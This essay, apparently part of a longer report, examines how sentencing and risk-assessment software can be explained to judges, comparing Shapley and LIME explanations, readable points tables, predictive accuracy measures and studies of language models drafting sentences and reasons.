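By this point, the judge could have six different figures for the effect of the robber's record:

| What the figure measures | Months |
|---|---|
| Fall in the suggestion if he had no previous convictions | 14 |
| Fall in the suggestion if he had one fewer | 7 |
| Shapley share, compared with a first offender who had no weapon and did not plead guilty | 11 |
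| Shapley share, compared with a robber who had one conviction, no weapon and a guilty plea | 5.5 |
| LIME, all variants weighted equally (2 × 5.5) | 11 |
| LIME, variants with a weapon weighted more heavily (2 × 6.7) | 13.4 |

The fourteen months, the seven months and both Shapley shares are all exact, but they measure the effect of the robber's record in different ways. They all come from the same known formula, so inspecting the software would not show which one is *the* effect. The LIME figures are approximations, but even an exact method would have to compare the robber with someone else.

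One way to choose among these figures is to consider what would happen if the judge were wrong. Suppose she cites the software's figure of 30 months, and an appeal court holds that both convictions are too old to count. If she had said the record accounted for 11 months, the court might subtract 11 and leave 19. If she had said 5.5, it might leave 24.5. But the software would have suggested 16 months for the same robber without a record, so only 14 gives the right correction.

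Now suppose the court also finds that the weapon was really a mobile phone. Removing the weapon alone lowers the suggestion by 16 months. If the court took off 14 months for the record and 16 for the weapon, it would subtract the six months for the combination twice, and the robber would go free, although the software would have suggested six months. The Shapley shares of 11 and 13 now give the right answer, because 30 − 11 − 13 = 6. So the best figure depends on which facts are in dispute, and the judge can't know that when she passes sentence.

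She could more safely state the whole comparison instead of using "accounts for": "The software would have suggested 16 months for the same robbery by a man with no convictions." That is true, and the defence can check it by running the software again. But it only describes what the software would do and doesn't give a reason for adding 14 months.

To justify the whole increase, she would have to explain why having both a record and a weapon should add six months beyond what each adds separately. A court might think that a man who has been punished before and then arms himself is especially blameworthy, or that the formula counts the same dangerousness twice. The Shapley method assigns three of the six months to each factor because it treats the factors symmetrically, but there may be no legal reason to treat them that way.

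### Small changes and related facts

A small change in the case can also change the explanation a good deal. If the robber had three convictions instead of two, the suggestion would rise from 30 months to 37. Compared with the same first offender as before, the Shapley share of his record would rise from 11 months to 16.5, and that of his weapon from 13 to 14.5, so the largest factor would now be his record instead of his weapon. That could matter under a law like the one proposed in a 2022 Canadian bill, which, as Babic and Cohen report, called for "the reasons or principal factors" that led to a prediction.

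The suggestion itself changed in that example, but an explanation can also change when the software treats two people identically. For example, a program might add 12 months for anyone under 21 and make no other use of age. If one defendant turns 21 on the day he is sentenced and another turns 22, neither gets the extra year. LIME explains each man's result by fitting a straight line to variants whose ages are spread evenly over the year on either side of his own. The older man's variants are all at least 21, so his explanation is that age makes no difference. Half of the younger man's variants are under 21, so his explanation is that being a year older lowers the term by nine months, although being older would not actually lower his term at all.

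Chance can have a similar effect, because programs often draw the variants at random and two runs on the same case may use different ones. If 40% of the variants in one run of the robbery example involve a weapon, and 60% in another, LIME's figure for each conviction will be about 5.2 months in the first run and 5.8 in the second, assuming the samples are otherwise balanced. Drawing many more variants shrinks this difference, but it doesn't correct the explanation given to the man who has just turned 21, which is wrong even when the variants are perfectly even.

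Facts that tend to occur together are a harder problem. For first offenders who did not plead guilty, the robbery formula gives 12 months, plus 10 if they showed a weapon. The court's file also contains the offender's address, which the formula does not use. Suppose half of these robbers live in one district, and 80% of that half showed a weapon, compared with 20% of the others. The average suggestion is then 17 months. For a man from the district who showed a weapon, the formula gives 22 months, five more than average.

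To calculate Shapley shares from an average, a program has to fill in the features it has not yet added. SHAP, as Babic and Cohen describe it, does this with a conditional expectation, using people who share the features already known. Someone known only to live in the district has an 80% chance of having shown a weapon, so his expected suggestion is 20 months. If the address is added first, it adds three months and the weapon adds two. If the weapon is added first, it adds all five and the address adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives 1.5 months for the address and 3.5 for the weapon. A judge who read that the man's address had added six weeks to his suggested term would rightly be alarmed, even though the formula never used the address.

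A program can avoid this by filling in the missing features from the whole population, regardless of the known ones. The address then gets nothing and the weapon gets five months. But the program may then run the software on people who could not exist. In Northpointe's COMPAS example, a 51-year-old man was first arrested at 33. If the program changes his current age to 25 and leaves the rest alone, it creates a 25-year-old who was first arrested at 33. Developers fitted the software to real people, so its output for him may be meaningless but would still affect the shares.

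Neither version is always better. Suppose the software did use addresses, and addresses in that city were closely related to ethnicity. Filling in from similar people could then give ethnicity a share even though the software never received it as an input. That would misdescribe the calculation but be a useful warning about its effect. Filling in from the whole population would give ethnicity no share, which is accurate but could falsely reassure a judge.

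These examples use formulas small enough to work out by hand. They show how the problems arise, but not how often they would affect a real sentencing system.

### The "bait and switch" charge

Babic and Cohen think that post-hoc methods give people a second model whose outputs resemble those of the first, instead of the promised reasons for a prediction. Knowing the actual reasons would help people trust the prediction, act on it or challenge it. Babic and Cohen also consider such explanations non-unique, made up after the fact and insincere, though not intended to deceive.

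Their main example is an imaginary law school that admits students on the basis of a test score and a grade average. In the data they created for 150 applicants, a straight-line rule misclassified nine and a small neural network with a curved boundary misclassified six. The school uses the network and explains its decisions with a straight line that fits the curve well near the average applicant but is misleading far from it. A rejected applicant with a test score of 175 would conclude from the line that she needed a grade average of about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4. The school could draw a different line for her, but that line would give the wrong result for somebody else, and applicants who compared their explanations would find that the school had given them different rules.

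Guidance of this kind matters less at sentencing than in admissions, because the robber has no later application to improve. It is more useful to a prisoner seeking parole. Babic and Cohen's complaint about sincerity matters more for a sentencing judge, who may be tempted to repeat the explanation in court as though it were the reason for the software's figure.

Babic and Cohen illustrate the problem with post-hoc explanations by imagining a prisoner who asks a clerk why the judge refused him parole. The clerk looks through that morning's decisions and notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison. The prisoner has no diploma, so the clerk tells him that this was the reason. This explanation fits the data, but so might several others, and the judge may not have thought about diplomas at all. If everyone who got parole had been wearing a blue T-shirt,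 that would have fitted just as well. Babic and Cohen say that explanation algorithms cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

This goes too far for methods that can rerun the software. The clerk has only one morning's decisions and cannot ask the judge to decide the same case with a diploma added and then with a different T-shirt. LIME can do the equivalent as often as needed, since f(z) in its formula is the software's real output for an altered case. If changing only the T-shirt never changes the output, the software does not respond to the T-shirt. The analogy fits better when an explanation relies only on past records, or on what usually goes together in them. The share given to the robber's address was the same kind of mistake as the clerk's.

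Giving different people different explanations isn't insincere either. A weapon adds ten months to a first offender's sentence and sixteen to the robber's, so a court that told both men the truth would give them different figures. But a court would be wrong to present a local figure as a general rule. Nobody told the rejected law school applicant how far from her own grades the line was reliable, though she needed to know.

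The strongest of the three objections is that post-hoc explanations are not unique. It applies even to the Shapley shares, which used the robbery formula itself and contained no error. A supplier who wanted to play down the effect of criminal records could choose the reference robber with one conviction and truthfully report 5.5 months, while one who wanted to show that the software gave records substantial weight could report 14.

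Some scholars think the real cause of a decision matters less. Babic and Cohen discuss Gillian Hadfield's example of a bank that refuses a loan based on the output of a black-box algorithm. In her view, the bank may give any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low credit score, even if it does not know what caused the refusal. Her position extends the looser view of judicial candour to decisions made with software.

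Babic and Cohen reply with the example of a judge who gives Black defendants longer sentences and always cites their lack of remorse, but never cites it against white defendants. The stated reason could justify each sentence on its own, so the discrimination appears only when someone compares the cases. Like Günther and Kasirzadeh, they think people can demand more of software than of a judge, because a judge may not know her own motives, while developers can build models whose workings people can read.

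The reply shows why a lawful-sounding explanation should not end an inquiry into the software. It is a less convincing argument that post-hoc explanations are worthless when no readable model is available or a supplier refuses to replace its system. Babic and Cohen would make readable models the default without banning black boxes everywhere, and they name criminal justice as a prime example of a field where people should accept some loss of accuracy for a readable model.

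### What an approximation can still expose

The best argument for post-hoc explanations is that they can help people find mistakes. Babic and Cohen themselves quote Finale Doshi-Velez and colleagues, who say that explanations can prevent errors and help establish whether a system used a criterion inappropriately. An explanation can do this without being a complete or unique account of the software.

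If a court clerk enters a conviction twice, the explanation might read "three previous convictions: +16.5 months". A judge who knows the defendant has only two will spot the error, whether or not 16.5 is the best measure of its effect. A plain list of the inputs would also reveal the error, but when there are 137 inputs, a ranking would help a busy judge or defence lawyer decide which to check first.

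A ranking can also hide a missing mitigating factor if the reference person lacks that factor. If the clerk had instead forgotten to enter the guilty plea, the software would suggest 36 months, six too many. If the reference person had not pleaded guilty, the robber's entry would match theirs, so the plea would get a share of zero and be at the bottom of the ranking, where it is easy to overlook. If the reference person had pleaded guilty, the plea would get a share of six months.

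Running the software again with one fact changed is a more direct test and needs no ranking. If the Malaysian magistrate had been able to rerun Denis Modili's case with Christopher Mainol's age, and then with his occupation, she might have learned why the system recommended a longer term for Modili. The same test could reveal an unlawful factor. If a defendant's recommended term falls when someone changes only his nationality, then nationality affected the recommendation, however complex the model is.

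If the term stays the same when nationality changes, the result proves less than if the term changes, because another input, such as occupation, may carry much of the same information. A developer can also build a discriminatory model so that post-hoc methods give an innocuous account of it.

This kind of testing requires access to the software, though the supplier need not publish anything. A lawyer who guessed that record and weapon might interact could recover the whole robbery formula by entering five invented cases: one with no convictions, weapon or plea, one with only a single conviction, one with only a weapon, one with only a plea, and one with a single conviction and a weapon. The outputs would be 12, 16, 22, 6 and 29 months, and she could work out every weight by subtraction. A supplier with a trade secret therefore has an obvious reason to refuse access. Eric Loomis could check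 the answers that went into his COMPAS score. If he could also have changed an answer and seen how the score changed, he could have begun to test how much weight the software gave it.

How faithful an explanation needs to be therefore depends partly on what people do with it. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two benefits of letting people contest decisions: correcting errors and respecting their dignity. It also raises the question of whether explanations have to be faithful to the system's internal behaviour or need only be plausible approximations. An approximation may be enough for finding errors, provided that someone follows it up by checking the record or running the software again. It serves dignity less well, because if the court tells the robber that his record led to the figure when it was really his age, he will spend his appeal arguing about the wrong thing.

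In *Transparency versus explanation*, Esposito defends a looser standard. Like Zerilli and colleagues, she thinks explanations of algorithms need not disclose the machine's operations. She requires only that they be reformulations that make sense to the people who receive them. This is a sensible way to talk to a defendant who has no interest in weighted sums, but a reformulation can make sense and still be wrong about the software. The younger man's explanation, that another year of age would save him nine months, was wrong in this way.

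An explanation also has to be legally meaningful, and there is little evidence on whether algorithms can give one that is. In *Justitia ex machina*, Kolkman, Bex and colleagues (2024) describe an AI system they helped to develop for traffic-violation appeals at a Dutch court, which they studied through interviews, observation, documents and an experiment with users. The main findings they list are that there were tensions between the officials and the algorithm, that using the system affected legal experts' decisions, and that such systems work best in support of human decision-makers. At least one legal scholar has cited the study as showing that algorithms cannot give legally meaningful explanations, but it is better evidence that an algorithm's suggestions influence lawyers. Traffic appeals are also much narrower than sentencing for robbery.

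The robber's figures suggest that an explanation is more useful when a judge has a standard to compare it with. An English judge can compare the six months taken off for his guilty plea with the reduction in the guideline. She has no such standard for the 11 months attributed to his record. Under the guideline, previous convictions can make a robbery more serious, but she must decide how much his two should add.

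## Models a judge can read directly

A court could avoid the problems of post-hoc explanations by using software that needs no separate explanation. An inherently interpretable model, or glass box, is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. One example is a points table, which gives each fact about a case a fixed number of points and adds them up. The robbery formula fits into such a table without losing anything:

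| Fact | Months |
|---|---|
| Every robbery | 12 |
| Each previous conviction, if the robber showed no weapon | +4 |
| Each previous conviction, if he showed a weapon | +7 |
| Showed a weapon | +10 |
| Pleaded guilty | −6 |

For the robber with two convictions, a weapon and a guilty plea, the judge adds 12 + 14 + 10 − 6 and gets 30 months. If her screen shows 37, the extra seven months match what one more conviction would add for an armed robber, so she knows to check his record first. She can also work out what the software would have suggested for an unarmed man or a first offender, without asking the supplier to run it again.

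The method that produces a points table can be much more complicated than the table. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, describe a rule that a machine-learning program found by searching many combinations of factors. It predicts rearrest within two years for anyone with more than three prior crimes, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior crimes. For everyone else, it predicts no rearrest. Garrett and Rudin report that this rule predicted as well as COMPAS, which has up to 137 inputs.

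### The argument for a right to a glass box

Brandon Garrett is a law professor, and Cynthia Rudin is a computer scientist who also worked on the attempt to reconstruct the COMPAS age formula. They argue that judges and legislators tolerate secret or incomprehensible software because they believe it performs better. Critics of such software often believe this too, so they treat the issue as a choice between accuracy and openness.

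Garrett and Rudin argue that courts do not have to choose between accuracy and readability, because glass boxes can be at least as accurate as black boxes. In their view, black boxes do "predictably worse" in criminal justice because criminal records are full of errors, which lawyers and judges cannot detect when they cannot read the model. They argue that the government should have to justify any use of a black box in a criminal case, since defendants' constitutional rights are at stake and secrecy brings no offsetting benefit. They do not claim that courts should necessarily use AI.

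Like Chesterman, Garrett and Rudin treat complexity and secrecy as separate problems. Even with a simple model, a company could show a defendant how it calculated his own score but withhold the rest, so that nobody could test the model on other people. They therefore want a model that people can read and an evaluation that other researchers can repeat. In *AI and Criminal Procedure Rights*, they and five co-authors also asked the U.S. National Institute of Justice for independent testing and interpretability.

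One of their examples is software that New York City's medical examiner used to analyse mixtures of DNA from several people. After a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the source code, concerns about the program's accuracy emerged and the office stopped using it. In Pennsylvania, an appeal court refused to let independent scientists review a similar program, partly because the company could not sell it if it were available for free. The New York case is good evidence for disclosure but weaker evidence for simplicity, because experts can find faults in source code that a judge could not read.

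Garrett and Rudin acknowledge that the vast majority of risk tools are not black boxes, because government agencies developed them and set out how to score each factor. A right to a glass box would therefore change little for a tool like the Public Safety Assessment. It would matter much more for COMPAS or a system like Malaysia's. Taken literally, it would also exclude language models from sentencing unless the government could justify an exception.

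### How well the tools predict

The simplest measure of a risk tool is accuracy, the share of its predictions that are right, but it can mislead. If fewer than 5% of defendants reoffend, a tool that always predicts "no" will be right more than 95% of the time and still be useless. Researchers therefore often report the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. The AUC does not depend on the cutoff between low and high risk. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect.

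Suppose a court releases five people. Two of them, who scored 5 and 2, reoffend. The other three, who scored 4, 3 and 1, do not. Pairing each reoffender with each non-reoffender gives six pairs. The person who scored 5 ranks above all three non-reoffenders, while the person who scored 2 ranks above only one. The tool has put four of the six pairs in the right order, so its AUC is about 0.67.

Real tools do about as well as this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment, that found AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. Another review, of nine tools used in sentencing, found AUCs from 0.42, which is worse than chance, to 0.82. In studies with more than 500 people, the range was 0.57 to 0.75. Even at 0.75, a tool puts about a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order.

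These ranges support Garrett and Rudin only indirectly, because they combine studies of different tools and different populations. A fair test would run a glass-box model and a black-box model on the same people. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also looked at simulations comparing machine learning with older methods of predicting crime, and found mixed evidence that machine learning does better. They suggest this is because complex models gain most from data with intricate patterns, such as images, sound and text. A risk tool has only a few simple inputs, such as age, criminal record and employment, so a complex model may find little that a simple one misses.

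Mixed evidence gives good reason to doubt that a court must accept worse forecasts in return for a readable model. It does not show that complex models never predict better, let alone that they predictably do worse. Garrett and Rudin expect worse results from complex models because people can catch errors in a glass box. AUC cannot test this because it measures how a tool performs on the records as they stand, without a judge who might notice that a clerk entered a conviction twice. To test it, researchers would have to compare judges using each kind of tool.

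### A direct comparison on one county's records

Sun and Shen (2026) compare readable and opaque models more directly in *AI-Assisted Sentencing Modeling Under Explainability Constraints*. Despite the title, their model predicts reoffending within two years and does not suggest sentences. Much of the article describes a proposed design for courts, but it also reports results on the records of 6,172 defendants from Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica collected for its analysis of COMPAS.

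The model is more flexible than a points table. Each factor has its own curve, so the first three convictions might raise the risk steeply while later ones add little. The model can also include joint terms for pairs of factors, like the one for record and weapon in the robbery formula. Sun and Shen fitted it to people assessed up to June 2014 and tested it on 1,543 people assessed in the second half of that year. Its AUC was 0.71, compared with 0.70 for a random forest, 0.71 for another method that combines many decision trees, 0.72 for a neural network and 0.69 for a short list of rules. A model with an AUC 0.01 higher puts one more pair in every hundred in the right order.

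This supports the claim that opaque models offer little or no gain, but the comparison has weaknesses. The neural network's figure comes from a 2017 paper by other researchers, whose model used twelve inputs, while the readable model used seven. According to the article, the records end in April 2016, so they can't cover a full two years of possible reoffending for anyone in the test group. Sun and Shen acknowledge that results from one county may not hold elsewhere, and they did not test whether judges understand the model.

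Sun and Shen say their explanations are exact because the model's own terms add up to its output. But the terms are in unfamiliar units. In one of their illustrations, three previous convictions add 0.8 to a defendant's "log-odds" of reoffending, a scale statisticians use because contributions can be added together on it. That raises a 40% risk to about 60%, but a 10% risk to only about 20%. So a judge could read the figure correctly and still have little idea how much the convictions mattered.

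Exact terms also depend on a starting point, as Shapley values do. If the robbery formula started from a robber with one conviction instead of none, the weapon's own term would rise from 10 months to 13, although the software would still suggest 30 months for this robber. But a judge who has the whole formula can make any comparison she needs.

### When readability does cost accuracy

In *Sentencing and the Conflict Between Algorithmic Accuracy and Transparency*, Ryberg and Petersen (2022) argue that a moral dilemma does not arise merely because a black box predicts somewhat better than the best readable model. A conflict between accuracy and transparency may have no real ethical significance, and even when it does, there may be ways to resolve it without trading one for the other.

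A black box's extra accuracy may have no proper use in sentencing. It might have a higher AUC only because it is better at predicting arrests for driving without a licence, and a judge deciding how long to imprison a robber would lose almost nothing by giving that up. Someone who thinks sentences should depend only on desert would go further and say that no forecast, however accurate, should affect their length, so there is no trade-off between accuracy and readability.

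A developer can sometimes build a complex model's extra accuracy into a readable one. If the complex model predicts better because youth and previous violence matter more in combination, the developer can add a line for that combination to the points table. A court might gain more accuracy by correcting its criminal records than by buying a more complex model.

Neither answer covers every case. If a black box could identify many more of the people who will commit serious violence than any readable model could, future victims would have a strong claim to weigh against the defendant's interest in understanding his score. Garrett and Rudin allow for this by proposing a presumption that strong evidence could overcome. The figures above don't suggest a gain that large.

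### A readable model of past sentences

There is much less research on readable models of sentences than on readable models of risk. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Assault Sentence Prediction in New Zealand*, an early experiment, Rodger, Lensen and Betkier (2022) used 302 court decisions on assault and related offences, with sentences ranging from nothing to fourteen and a half years. They removed the sentence lengths from the text and measured how prominent each word or phrase of up to three words was in each decision. They then fitted a weighted sum of these measures to the sentences, using a method that favours models with few phrases.

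Rodger and colleagues kept a quarter of the decisions aside for testing. The model's prediction differed from the judge's sentence by an average of 11.76 months on the test decisions, compared with 6.05 months on the decisions used to train it. They considered this encouraging for a first attempt, but not good enough for use in court. With an average error of nearly a year, a suggestion of 30 months would be little help to a judge choosing between two years and three. They also pointed out that "error" here means only a difference from the judge's sentence, since nobody knows which sentence was correct.

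Many of the phrases with large weights make legal sense. "Sexual" raised the predicted sentence. New Zealand's appeal courts sort some offences into bands of seriousness, and "band 4" raised the prediction more than "band 3". "Nuku", the name of a guideline judgment for a less serious form of wounding, lowered the prediction.

These phrases are also a problem for using the model to advise a judge. A judge writes "band 4" after deciding how serious the offence was, which is a large part of choosing the sentence. A judge who wanted a suggestion before then would have only the case papers, and the model might do considerably worse on those.

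Other weights are harder to defend. "Taxi" was associated with longer sentences, and "spoon" and "ambulance" with shorter ones. Rodger and colleagues suspect that the model had partly learned the peculiarities of individual cases. They noticed the problem because they could read the weights. A judge who saw that "taxi" had lengthened a suggested term would likewise know to ignore the increase.

The word "young" was also associated with longer sentences, and Rodger and colleagues leave the reason for later research. The word may often have described the victim. A victim's youth can be a good reason for a longer sentence, while an offender's youth is often a reason for a shorter one, but the model counts the word without recording whom it describes. A judge could therefore see that "young" had lengthened the suggested sentence without knowing whether that was justified.

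Rodger and colleagues also suggest a tool that shows the judge similar past cases and their sentences without making a prediction. It might do more than a weighted sum to help her sentence consistently, because she could read those cases and decide whether they were really like the current one.

### Youth as a risk and as a reason for leniency

A judge may understand exactly what a weight means and still have no reason to apply it. Suppose a risk table gives three points to anyone under 21 and one point for each previous conviction. A 19-year-old man being sentenced for his third robbery, with two previous convictions, gets five points, three of them for his age, while a 45-year-old man with the same record gets two.

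The judge can see that age accounts for the whole difference between the two scores. But the younger man's immaturity may also make him less blameworthy, and she cannot determine from the table whether public protection or desert should prevail.

The judge could subtract the three points for age, which would give the young man the same score as the older man, two. That would understate his risk if the table is accurate about young offenders, and it would treat him like an older man rather than give him credit for immaturity. She could instead use the full score when deciding how closely to supervise him after release, and ignore it when setting his prison term. This might well be sensible, but she would have to justify it by appealing to the purposes of punishment. The table shows her how much of the score comes from age, which a judge with a COMPAS score cannot find out.

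The one-sentence rule that Garrett and Rudin describe is an even clearer example. It predicts rearrest for a 19-year-old man with no criminal record, but not for a 24-year-old man with three prior crimes. Anyone can understand the rule in a few seconds. Yet a judge who gave the first man a longer sentence because of that prediction would be punishing him more for being young and male.

Sun and Shen required their model's predicted risk never to rise as a person gets older. They say that such constraints make a model easier to interpret because its results agree with established research on age and crime. This may help a judge believe the forecast, but it does not give her a reason to lengthen a young man's sentence. Sun and Shen acknowledge the wider question of whether predictions should influence sentences at all, and leave it open.

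### What the output means and how often it is wrong

A judge who can add up the nineteen-year-old's five points may still not know what a score of five means. Moore, Gill and colleagues (2025), in *Concerning the Responsible Use of AI in the U.S. Criminal Justice System*, recommend that a system show her "how much risk, and risk of what". Labels such as "high risk" are a poor substitute. In research the article cites, mock jurors greatly overestimated the probabilities behind such labels. The Santa Fe Institute's announcement of the article, *Can courts safeguard fairness in an AI age?* (2025), gives "7% probability of rearrest for a violent felony" as an example of what a judge should see instead. In it, Moore says these tools can be useful if the judge understands what the output means, including the kinds of mistakes the system can make.

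Suppose the court's software reports that 50 of every 100 people with five points had a new conviction within two years. The judge would need to know whether those convictions were mostly for robbery or for shoplifting, and whether the figure holds for the people who come before her own court. Moore and colleagues call for regular audits in each jurisdiction, because an old forecast can become too high if, for example, a new programme diverts people from crime. They also want a system to report when a forecast is less certain because its data include few similar defendants.

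Researchers can check such a figure by measuring its calibration, which is how closely the predicted rate matches the actual one. Very few studies of risk tools report calibration, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. A tool can have a good AUC and still be badly calibrated, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If the software doubled every probability, changing 10% to 20% and 25% to 50%, its AUC would stay the same.

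A judge cannot learn a readable model's error rates from its points or curves either. When Sun and Shen divided people into higher and lower risk, their model wrongly put 38.2% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend in the higher group, compared with 26.8% of the white defendants who did not. They could make these rates equal by using different cut-offs for the two groups, but the model then missed 42.8% of the Black defendants who did reoffend, up from 33.5%, and its overall accuracy fell from 66.9% to 64.2%.

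Moore and colleagues want a clear account of how a system works, as well as output that people can understand. They suggest the public might demand to know why the system uses particular factors and weights. The developer of the risk table could answer that people under 21 had more new convictions, which is a good reason to include age in a forecast. The nineteen-year-old's lawyer could accept that answer and still argue that his client's immaturity calls for a shorter sentence. The judge would have to respond to that argument herself.

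## Language models that write the reasons themselves

A judge who uses a points table still has to write the reasons for the sentence, but a language model will write them for her. Suppose she gives one the robber's papers and asks for draft sentencing remarks, and it writes: "You threatened your victim with a weapon, and you have two previous convictions. I accept that you are sorry and that your sister depends on you. With credit for your plea, the shortest sentence I can pass is 30 months."

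A judge who sees only "30 months" on a screen knows that she still needs reasons. This draft gives reasons, and even mentions the remorse and the disabled sister, which the robbery formula left out, so it seems complete. That makes the judge much less likely to ask why the figure is 30 months and not 24, though she knows no more about that than before.

*JudgeMeNot* (Razumenko, Sturm and Grinberg, 2026) describes a way to turn a judge's past decisions into training material, so that a model imitates that judge's reasoning in Hebrew. A judge could easily mistake such a model's draft for her own thinking, because it might sound like her.

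### How many judges use them

Few American federal judges report using AI to write or decide anything. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) describes a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 federal judges, of whom 112 replied. Of those who replied, 38.4% had never used any of the listed AI tools in their work, and 22.4% used one at least weekly. The most common use was legal research, at 30%. Of the 110 judges who answered the question about uses, two used AI to draft court documents such as orders and opinions, five used it to inform decisions, and two used it to make them.

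These numbers are a rough guide at best. The survey did not ask about sentencing separately, and 31 of the replies came from bankruptcy judges, who do not sentence anyone. Some judges may have been reluctant to admit using AI. The judges reported more use by their staff than by themselves, and a few did not know whether their staff used it. One judge described a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question, but ten of the eleven cases the tool cited were fake.

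A judge may sign machine-written reasons without having asked for them. In 2025, two judges acknowledged that their staff had used AI to help draft orders that contained errors, according to PYMNTS's *Study Finds 60% of Federal Judges Incorporate AI in Court Work* (2026).

### How a model arrives at a term

A language model writes all its text, including any prison term, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it could add, given the case papers, the judge's request and what it has written so far. The software picks one of these tokens, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats.

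Suppose a draft has reached the words "the sentence is", and the model gives 24 months a probability of 25%, 30 months 50% and 36 months 25%. (A real model would spread its probabilities over many more options.) The software picks at random using these probabilities and gets 30. If the reasons come next, the model writes them with "30 months" already in the text, so it writes reasons that plausibly follow a sentence of 30 months. If the software had picked 24, the model would have justified 24. The reasons are unlikely to mention that the number was picked at random.

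It helps if the judge asks for the reasons before the term, because the model then calculates the term from text that includes them. But everything else in the case file can still affect the term. Suppose the file includes a note in which the prosecutor asks for 36 months, and the note changes the three probabilities to 15%, 45% and 40%. The average suggestion rises from 30 months to 31.5. The most likely figure is still 30, though, and a draft with that figure could be identical to one written without the note. To detect the note's influence, the judge would have to compare many drafts generated with it to many generated without it.

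Developers can remove the randomness by having the software always pick the most probable token. The judge would then get 30 months every time, with or without the note. This makes the draft repeatable but hides from her that 24 and 36 were serious possibilities.

A model's training also gives reason to doubt its stated reasons. Developers train models on judicial opinions, among much else, and the remarks in a robbery case usually discuss the weapon, the record and the plea. A model can learn that such remarks accompany such sentences even if something else determines the sentence it produces. Eric Posner, a law professor, made a similar point in an April 2026 lecture reported in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He said that AI learns the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in opinions, without access to the motives and institutional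 pressures that shape real decisions. He also thought it unclear whether the reasons a model gives are the ones that led to its decision.

### Comparing models' sentences with judges' sentences

Most research on language models and sentencing has compared the sentences the models suggest with those judges impose. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), from the University of Haifa, gave two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence, to 123 retired judges and to GPT, Gemini and Claude. The models received three kinds of prompt: the case alone, the case with some worked examples, and the case with an instruction to reason step by step. Their sentences varied significantly less than the judges' did, and every model's sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were.

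The study concludes that a properly prompted model can sentence more accurately than human judges. It acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence, but argues that a model that matches the judges' average better than the judges themselves do must also be closer to any plausible correct sentence.

This does not follow. Suppose five judges give 12, 24, 30, 36 and 48 months for the same crime. Their average is 30 months, and they differ from it by 9.6 months on average. A model that gives 36 months differs from it by only 6, so it does better than the judges on this test. But if the just sentence was 18 months, the model is 18 months too high, while the judges are wrong by 14.4 months on average. Being close to the average is a good sign only if the average is close to the right answer, which it is not if judges generally punish too harshly, as Thomsen believes.

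The lower variation is also less impressive because the 123 judges are different people, while one model's repeated answers all come from the same parameters. A defendant might still benefit, since his sentence would depend less on which judge he got, but every court using the model would share its mistakes. The abstract identifies the models only by brand, and one version of GPT can behave quite differently from the next.

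*Comparing AI and Human judges* (2026), a pilot study on real cases, found that the models' sentences correlated strongly with those the courts had imposed. The models were about as severe as the judges, and their sentences were largely consistent across models and repeated runs. Gazal Ayal, Farber and Elyoseph (2024) posted the pilot's data as *AI and Human Judges DATA 171024.csv* in October 2024, so the models used are at least two years old, and their developers have since released much newer ones. The file is only 4.4 kilobytes.

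A model could match the courts' sentences very closely and still write remarks that have little to do with how it chose the sentence, so even a strong correlation does not test the reasons it gives.

### Prestige, precedent and sympathy

Another way to study a model is to change one fact and see whether the outcome changes. Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, did this with DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and two versions of ChatGPT 5, Instant and Thinking. Newer models have since superseded all five. In the one scenario that asked for a prison term, someone had systematically stolen from patients. Half the prompts described the thief as a doctor and half as a receptionist. Each figure below is an average of ten answers, converted here from years to months:

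| Model | Receptionist | Doctor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | 37 | 39 | +2 |
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | 41 | 40 | −1 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 25 | 38 | +13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47 | 44 | −3 |

Claude Sonnet 4 is missing because it gave no usable sentence length in up to 30 attempts. In earlier research, people gave the more prestigious defendant about eight months more. Liu notes that the models' differences were smaller on average, though DeepSeek's was 13 months. With only ten answers per prompt, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

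It is also debatable whether the longer sentence for a doctor is a bias. A doctor who steals from patients may have abused their trust more seriously than a receptionist, and courts commonly treat abuse of trust as an aggravating factor. A judge would want to know whether DeepSeek added the 13 months for that reason or because of the doctor's status, but she could not determine this from the figures.

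For a judge, the differences between models may matter more. The same receptionist would get 25 months from DeepSeek and 47 from Gemini. Each model could presumably write fluent reasons for its own figure, and a judge who consulted only one would not know how different the other's figure was.

Liu's other scenarios did not involve prison terms. The models rated a student's moral character between 0.5 and 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale if a classmate had broken her iPad, compared with 0.5 points for people. In a discrimination case, they awarded employees between about 1.6 and 3.1 times as much if the employer was a prestigious company, compared with a human benchmark of three times as much. When rating the likelihood of a death sentence, the models were less influenced than people by an expert witness's university, but their ratings ranged from 3 to 9 out of 10.

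*Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o, another superseded model, on an appeal in a war crimes case, which did not involve choosing a sentence. The study repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 31 American federal judges. Versions of the case differed in how sympathetically they portrayed the defendant and how consistent the lower court's decision was with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, and sympathy did not. Law students had responded in the same way, but the judges had been influenced by sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried several ways of prompting GPT-4o to act more like a judge, but none worked.

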